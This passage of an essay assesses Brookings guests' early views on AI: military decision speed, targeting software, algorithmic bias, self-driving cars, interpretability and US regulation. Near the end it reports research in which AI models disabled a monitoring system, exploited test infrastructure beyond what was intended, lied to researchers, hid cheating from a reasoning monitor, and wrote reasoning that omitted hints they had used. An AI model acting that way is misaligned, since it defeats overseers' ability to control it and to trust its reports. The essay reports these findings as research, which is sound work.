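On the economy, both are closer to Villasenor than to Allen. But Chan still wanted the United States to keep its lead in a few areas, especially hacking and defending against it, because it would be dangerous for China to get the most capable system first and try it out on American networks. This position is more useful than either of the earlier ones because it identifies where falling behind would do harm.

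### Hyperwar and the decision loop

Allen used the term hyperwar for fighting so fast that a side is at a disadvantage if it keeps a human in the decision loop. He explained it to Wittes using the OODA loop, a military model in which a commander repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. A ship's crew under missile attack, for example, has to spot the missiles, work out where they are heading, choose which to shoot at and fire. If the attacker can change course before the crew finishes these steps, the crew is always responding to a situation that has already changed.

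Allen wanted AI to speed up most of the loop. It could gather and sort intelligence, remove what was irrelevant and offer the commander a workable plan. The armed forces would pick suitable officers early in their careers and train them to be comfortable accepting such plans very quickly.

Allen's solution is hard to reconcile with his definition. If a human slows the side down, an officer who stops to question the machine's plan gives up some of the advantage, and one who has learned to accept plans quickly provides little check. Edelman described this second danger in 2026 as automation bias, the tendency to assume that the system must know better. His counterexample was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false.

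Stefanick had also written about AI and military decisions in a Brookings paper, *AI in the aether*. It begins from the view, which he attributes to the United States, Russia and China, that conflict increasingly takes place in people's thinking and decision-making. Edelman recalled that people had predicted 15 years earlier that cyberattacks would force governments to respond at the speed of the network. In practice, the United States usually chooses when and how to respond, often by other means. Hyperwar is more plausible for a ship defending itself against missiles than for a president deciding whether to go to war. Edelman worried most that AI would leave less time to talk after an accident, such as the loss of an aircraft, and so turn a misunderstanding into a war.

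Allen distinguished combat from the military's other work, such as maintenance, supply and medical care. An aircraft could detect a fault in flight and report it to the ground, so that mechanics had the right parts and manual pages ready when it landed. Software could estimate how much fuel and ammunition a tank battle would use, or warn that a unit would soon need care for burns. Wittes suggested that a complete ban on autonomous weapons would barely affect the military's use of AI, and Allen agreed.

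That may be true of the number of uses, but it leaves out an important one, software that helps people choose targets, which is neither routine supply work nor a weapon that fires by itself. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) records that the Pentagon had been working on using AI to analyze large amounts of data since April 2017, when it set up Project Maven.

Maven became a targeting system, and the United States used it in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and Palantir, which makes the software,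 says there is no evidence that it was at fault.

Allen was right that AI would greatly speed up the choice of targets. But this was not quite hyperwar, because nothing in these reports suggests that the Americans had to match the speed of Iran's decisions. If the officials are right about the outdated intelligence, the mistake came at the orienting stage, and going through the loop faster left less time for anyone to notice it.

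## Which risks did the guests take seriously, and what rules did they want?

Allen and West told Wittes in July 2020 that people had good reason to worry about biased software, unsafe cars and decisions nobody could explain, but they saw no need to worry about machines turning on humanity. Their book, *Turning Point*, is named for their belief that AI could go well or badly, depending mostly on public policy. They were right about bias, although the remedy they stressed is too narrow. They also thought the question of how to control AI could wait much longer than it could.

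### General rules and rules for one industry

According to the Brookings transcript, West distinguished problems that come up wherever people use AI from those that belong to one industry and need their own rules. The general problems were fairness, privacy, transparency, human safety and the question of who decides. In an interview about the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, West told Andy Fitch that privacy probably needs a general law. He said that health care and education already had substantial privacy rules while online shopping had few, and that weak protection in one industry exposes the others.

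Safety fits this scheme less well. A self-driving car and a program that reads X-rays can both kill someone, but they need quite different tests. West's own car-specific proposal was for more uniform rules across the 50 states, because a manufacturer can't build one model for Montana and another for Illinois.

West said the United States had mostly left decisions about AI to private companies. He wanted programmers, ethicists and social scientists to work out common standards together, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, already does for technical problems. He also wanted Congress to bring back something like its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised legislators until Republicans abolished it after winning the House in 1994. Both bodies can tell lawmakers what good practice is, but neither can make a company follow it, since NIST's standards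 are mostly voluntary.

### Biased software

West's main example of algorithmic bias, in which software works systematically worse for some groups than for others, was facial recognition. Developers had trained it mostly on pictures of white people, so it worked well for white people and badly for others. He recommended training it on more representative data.

The evidence on face recognition supports him. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test, Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 programs. When checking whether two photos showed the same person, many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some programs from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, probably because of their training photos.

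West called crime prediction the worst example he had seen, because software that predicts who will reoffend learns from the records of a criminal justice system that already discriminates. More data of the same kind would not help. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they make more arrests there, so even a complete record of arrests misrepresents who commits crimes.

People also disagree about what a fair prediction is. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin et al., 2016) examined a risk score used in Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had marked 45 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. The software's maker replied that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both claims were broadly correct. When two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect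 score generally cannot meet both standards, so people have to choose between them.

The guests' other example was lending. Banks once practised redlining, refusing mortgages to whole neighbourhoods. In the transcript, Allen warns of "digital redlining", in which software that is not given an applicant's race uses other information as a proxy for it.

Suppose 500 black and 500 white people apply to a bank for loans. Of the black applicants, 400 live in the south of the city and 100 in the north. For white applicants the numbers are reversed. The bank used to refuse loans in the south, so people there borrowed from expensive lenders and missed more payments. Software trained on those payments learns to reject everyone from the south. It turns down 80 percent of the black applicants and 20 percent of the white ones, even though it has no information about race. Deleting the address may not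 help, because the software can often infer it from where people shop or went to school.

The bank would find the gap only by comparing its results by race. American law requires most mortgage lenders to collect data on applicants' race but generally forbids other lenders from asking about it. West suggested to Fitch that outside auditors should assess an AI system's likely effects, and that developers should start with small pilots and monitor the results for different groups. This is better advice than only improving the data, because an audit can reveal the 80–20 gap whatever caused it.

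Wittes objected that bias can come from the designer as well as the data. The reply in the transcript goes straight to redlining, and nobody addressed the objection.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019), published the previous autumn, shows why it mattered. The study examined software that chose patients for extra care. The designers had built it to predict each patient's costs as a measure of how ill they were. But the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white ones, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the black share of patients selected automatically from about 18 to 47 percent. Even perfectly accurate cost data would have produced an unfair result, because the designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

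### Notes in the code

*Turning Point* also proposes that programmers annotate their code with each major decision and the basis for it, so that investigators could trace the cause if the software later harmed someone. The transcript attributes this proposal to Allen, and West made the same proposal to Fitch. Both versions address the problem that AI systems have millions of lines of code, too many for even a professional to understand.

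This works for software that people write by hand. If a line of a bank's program rejects anyone who has been in their job for less than two years, the programmer can note who chose two years and why. An applicant's lawyer could then challenge the reason.

A neural network, the kind of system behind most modern AI, turns its input into numbers and repeatedly multiplies and adds them, using other numbers called weights, until it produces an answer. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the desired ones and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Engineers write that program, which can be fairly short. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody chooses them individually, so nobody can write a note explaining them.

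Engineers still choose the training data, what the model predicts and how it is tested, and they can record those choices. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) had already proposed a similar record, a short document stating what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. In the hospital case, a note that cost was being used as a proxy for illness might have led someone to question that choice.

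Researchers can now recover some of a network's reasons after training. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, a method taught in school that it had not used. The researchers' technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

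A simpler method is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to the answers to test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. If such a model refused someone a loan, the lender couldn't be sure that the written reasoning gave the real reason.

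### Self-driving cars

West was confident that self-driving cars were "definitely safer" than human drivers. More than 40,000 people a year died on American roads, some 90 percent of accidents involved human error, and software does not get drunk or distracted. These facts show only that software would avoid certain human mistakes. It might make others, and West himself mentioned accidents in which a car's laser sensors had apparently misread the road.

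Better evidence has since supported him for one company. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless trips by Waymo, Google's sister company, with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The researchers work for Waymo. They studied only its cars, in a few cities, so the result may not hold for other companies' cars or for rural roads. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a competitor, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's permit.

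Wittes asked who would be responsible if someone put a Tesla in Autopilot mode and it failed. West said the question was almost completely unresolved, and that the responsible party might be the person in the car, the hardware maker or the software maker. In August 2025 a Florida jury considered almost exactly that case, a fatal crash from 2019. It assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver and one-third to Tesla, and awarded about $243 million against the company. The verdict gives little guidance on liability for driverless taxis, because Autopilot requires the driver to pay attention.

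American courts still decide such cases mainly under state laws on negligence and defective products. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 goes further. It makes a company responsible for how an approved car drives when it is driving itself, and generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for that driving. The law supports West's argument that liability was a problem for lawmakers to solve, not a fault of the technology.

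### Making rules in time

Meserole said in May 2020, according to the Brookings transcript, that lawmakers often solve such problems late because of a gap in expertise and a gap in time. Engineers seldom understand how governments make policy, and when Congress questioned Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, many members seemed not to know how Facebook worked. A new product also takes a few years to spread, its effects take a few more to become clear, and writing rules takes a few more after that. This can take a decade in all, by which time engineers have moved on to something else.

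Meserole had come to promote Techstream, a Brookings site meant to start the debate earlier. His best example was a system that Apple and Google were developing to warn phone users who had been near someone with COVID-19. An article on the site argued that the system probably did too little to protect privacy. Meserole disagreed, but he wanted people to have the debate before the system reached hundreds of millions of phones.

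However, early warnings do not guarantee action. Meserole also told Dews that he had built apps for Twitter in the late 2000s and could already see that its design rewarded extreme opinions, but Twitter kept growing.

The guests in February 2021 wanted governments to move faster. Landry Signé and his co-author Stephen Almond proposed regulatory reform offices, rules that specify results instead of methods, and room for experiments. Signé's example was Zipline, a Californian company that began delivering blood by drone in Rwanda because US rules did not allow it.

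Dews then quoted the paper's warning that regulation could stifle innovation "while failing to address its risks", and asked for a concrete example of the risks. According to the Brookings transcript, Signé mentioned cybersecurity and climate change, then described how the Australian state of New South Wales had used AI to find outdated requirements for paper documents and signatures. This example of AI saving businesses money did not answer Dews's question. The discussion covered how old rules can hold back a drone company, but included very little about how flexible rules would protect the public.

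Joshua Meltzer wanted countries to coordinate on AI. The G7, the G20, the OECD and several standards bodies were all working on it, and he proposed regular talks between national leaders to give these groups a common direction. He also wanted trade agreements to include rules on AI. Among allies, he worried most that the United States and the European Union would regulate AI differently. They have since done so, as the EU adopted a general AI law in 2024 and the United States still has none.

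### The malevolent machine

Wittes brought up the Terminator himself and gave most of the arguments against it. He said AI was seldom general-purpose, was never self-aware in the science-fiction sense, and tended to be very good at one thing. According to the transcript, Allen then called the fear of a robot enslaving humanity "vastly overblown" and said he expected AI to develop so slowly that nobody would have to worry for generations. The transcript's speaker labels may be unreliable, so the words could be West's. In 2021, Meltzer also set "Terminators" aside as something nobody was close to building.

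West was less sure when he spoke to Fitch. He expected humans to stay in control if they adopted the right policies, but warned that developments "could spiral out of control rather quickly" after bad decisions.

Wittes gave a fair description of the AI of 2020, when AlphaZero could not drive a car or write a letter. But nobody offered evidence for the estimate of "generations", and ChatGPT, which could attempt almost any task involving text, appeared little more than two years later. Companies now run such models as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision.

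By 2024 some agents were going beyond what their testers intended. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a hacking test in which the target computer failed to start. The model scanned the test network, found a badly configured management tool and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024), researchers at Apollo Research gave models a goal and let them discover that a monitoring system stood in the way. Some models switched it off in some trials. After misbehaving in these experiments, OpenAI's o1 usually answered the researchers' follow-up questions deceptively.

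None of these agents tried to enslave anyone, as machines do in films, and Apollo had designed its situations to give the models a reason to misbehave. But software can do serious damage without being malevolent or self-aware. An agent with a goal and access to other people's computers can do it if its overseers fail to notice, and training can make misbehaviour harder to notice. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could see a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it went on cheating but often stopped mentioning it.

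There is still a good case for dealing with present harms first. In Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo's AI encyclical* (2026), Nicol Turner Lee, director of the institution's Center for Technology Innovation, pointed to people whom algorithms already deny credit or a place in a hospital programme. Regulators know how to look for these harms, whereas forecasts of catastrophe depend on systems that nobody has built yet.

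Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from 2025, recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on the more urgent risks, but says they must also understand the threat to humanity's survival as AI approaches human ability. This ranking is more sensible than the one in the 2020 interview. If Meserole was right that rules can take a decade, governments must start writing them before a loss of control.

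### What Brookings scholars and Congress want now

In *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation*, West (2025) argued that public alarm about a new technology tends to lead to demands for government action. In *What experts and the public think about AI* (Turner Lee and Anderson, 2025), Monica Anderson of the Pew Research Center reported that only 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with nearly 60 percent of experts. More than half of each group worried about bias, and both groups wanted more regulation.

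In Brookings' *Tech outlooks for 2026* (February 2026), West said that without guardrails in the next three years, AI would be almost impossible to regulate because it would be part of everything people do online. He was responding to an order from President Trump that sought to limit state AI laws. Turner Lee said states that resisted could lose federal money for broadband. West noted that the order made exceptions, including for local rules on data centres, but he opposed its general aim.

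In 2020 West complained that differing state rules would hinder self-driving cars. In 2026 he feared that Washington would stop the states from acting and put nothing in place of their rules. The two positions are consistent if national rules replace the state ones.

The White House's national framework that March gave him grounds for this. In *America's AI governance crisis is a democracy crisis*, MacCleery (2026) wrote that the White House used it to urge Congress to override state laws, create no new regulator and shield developers from liability. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) wanted Congress to act quickly and find a path between self-regulation and strict approval before release. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who writes for Brookings, was more cautious about timing. In *Governing the AI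 Transition*, Wheeler (2026) counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in the states, and warned that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they already know.

In June Trump ordered a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release. Elham Tabassi, who directs Brookings' AI and Emerging Technology Initiative, doubted that it had "any teeth" to stop a release. Turner Lee supported testing but feared that a government with sole oversight of these models might use them for surveillance. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the president's AI accord still let companies define their own oversight.

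Congress had not passed a general AI law by late July, when Beier and MacCarthy called for one. MacCleery mentions two efforts from the spring: a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from Senator Marsha Blackburn, and a bill on overriding state laws that Representative Jay Obernolte was preparing. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley suggested that companies should need a licence to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or systems for risky uses such as facial recognition. Licensing is closer to the strict approach that Beier and MacCarthy hoped to avoid.

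The tests Trump ordered are for the most advanced models, so they probably would not cover the ordinary lending software that worried Allen and West. Existing discrimination laws still mostly govern that software. A Brookings event in December 2025, The Hamilton Project's *Opportunities and challenges in AI regulation* (2025), still addressed whether to adapt those laws to algorithms or write new ones.
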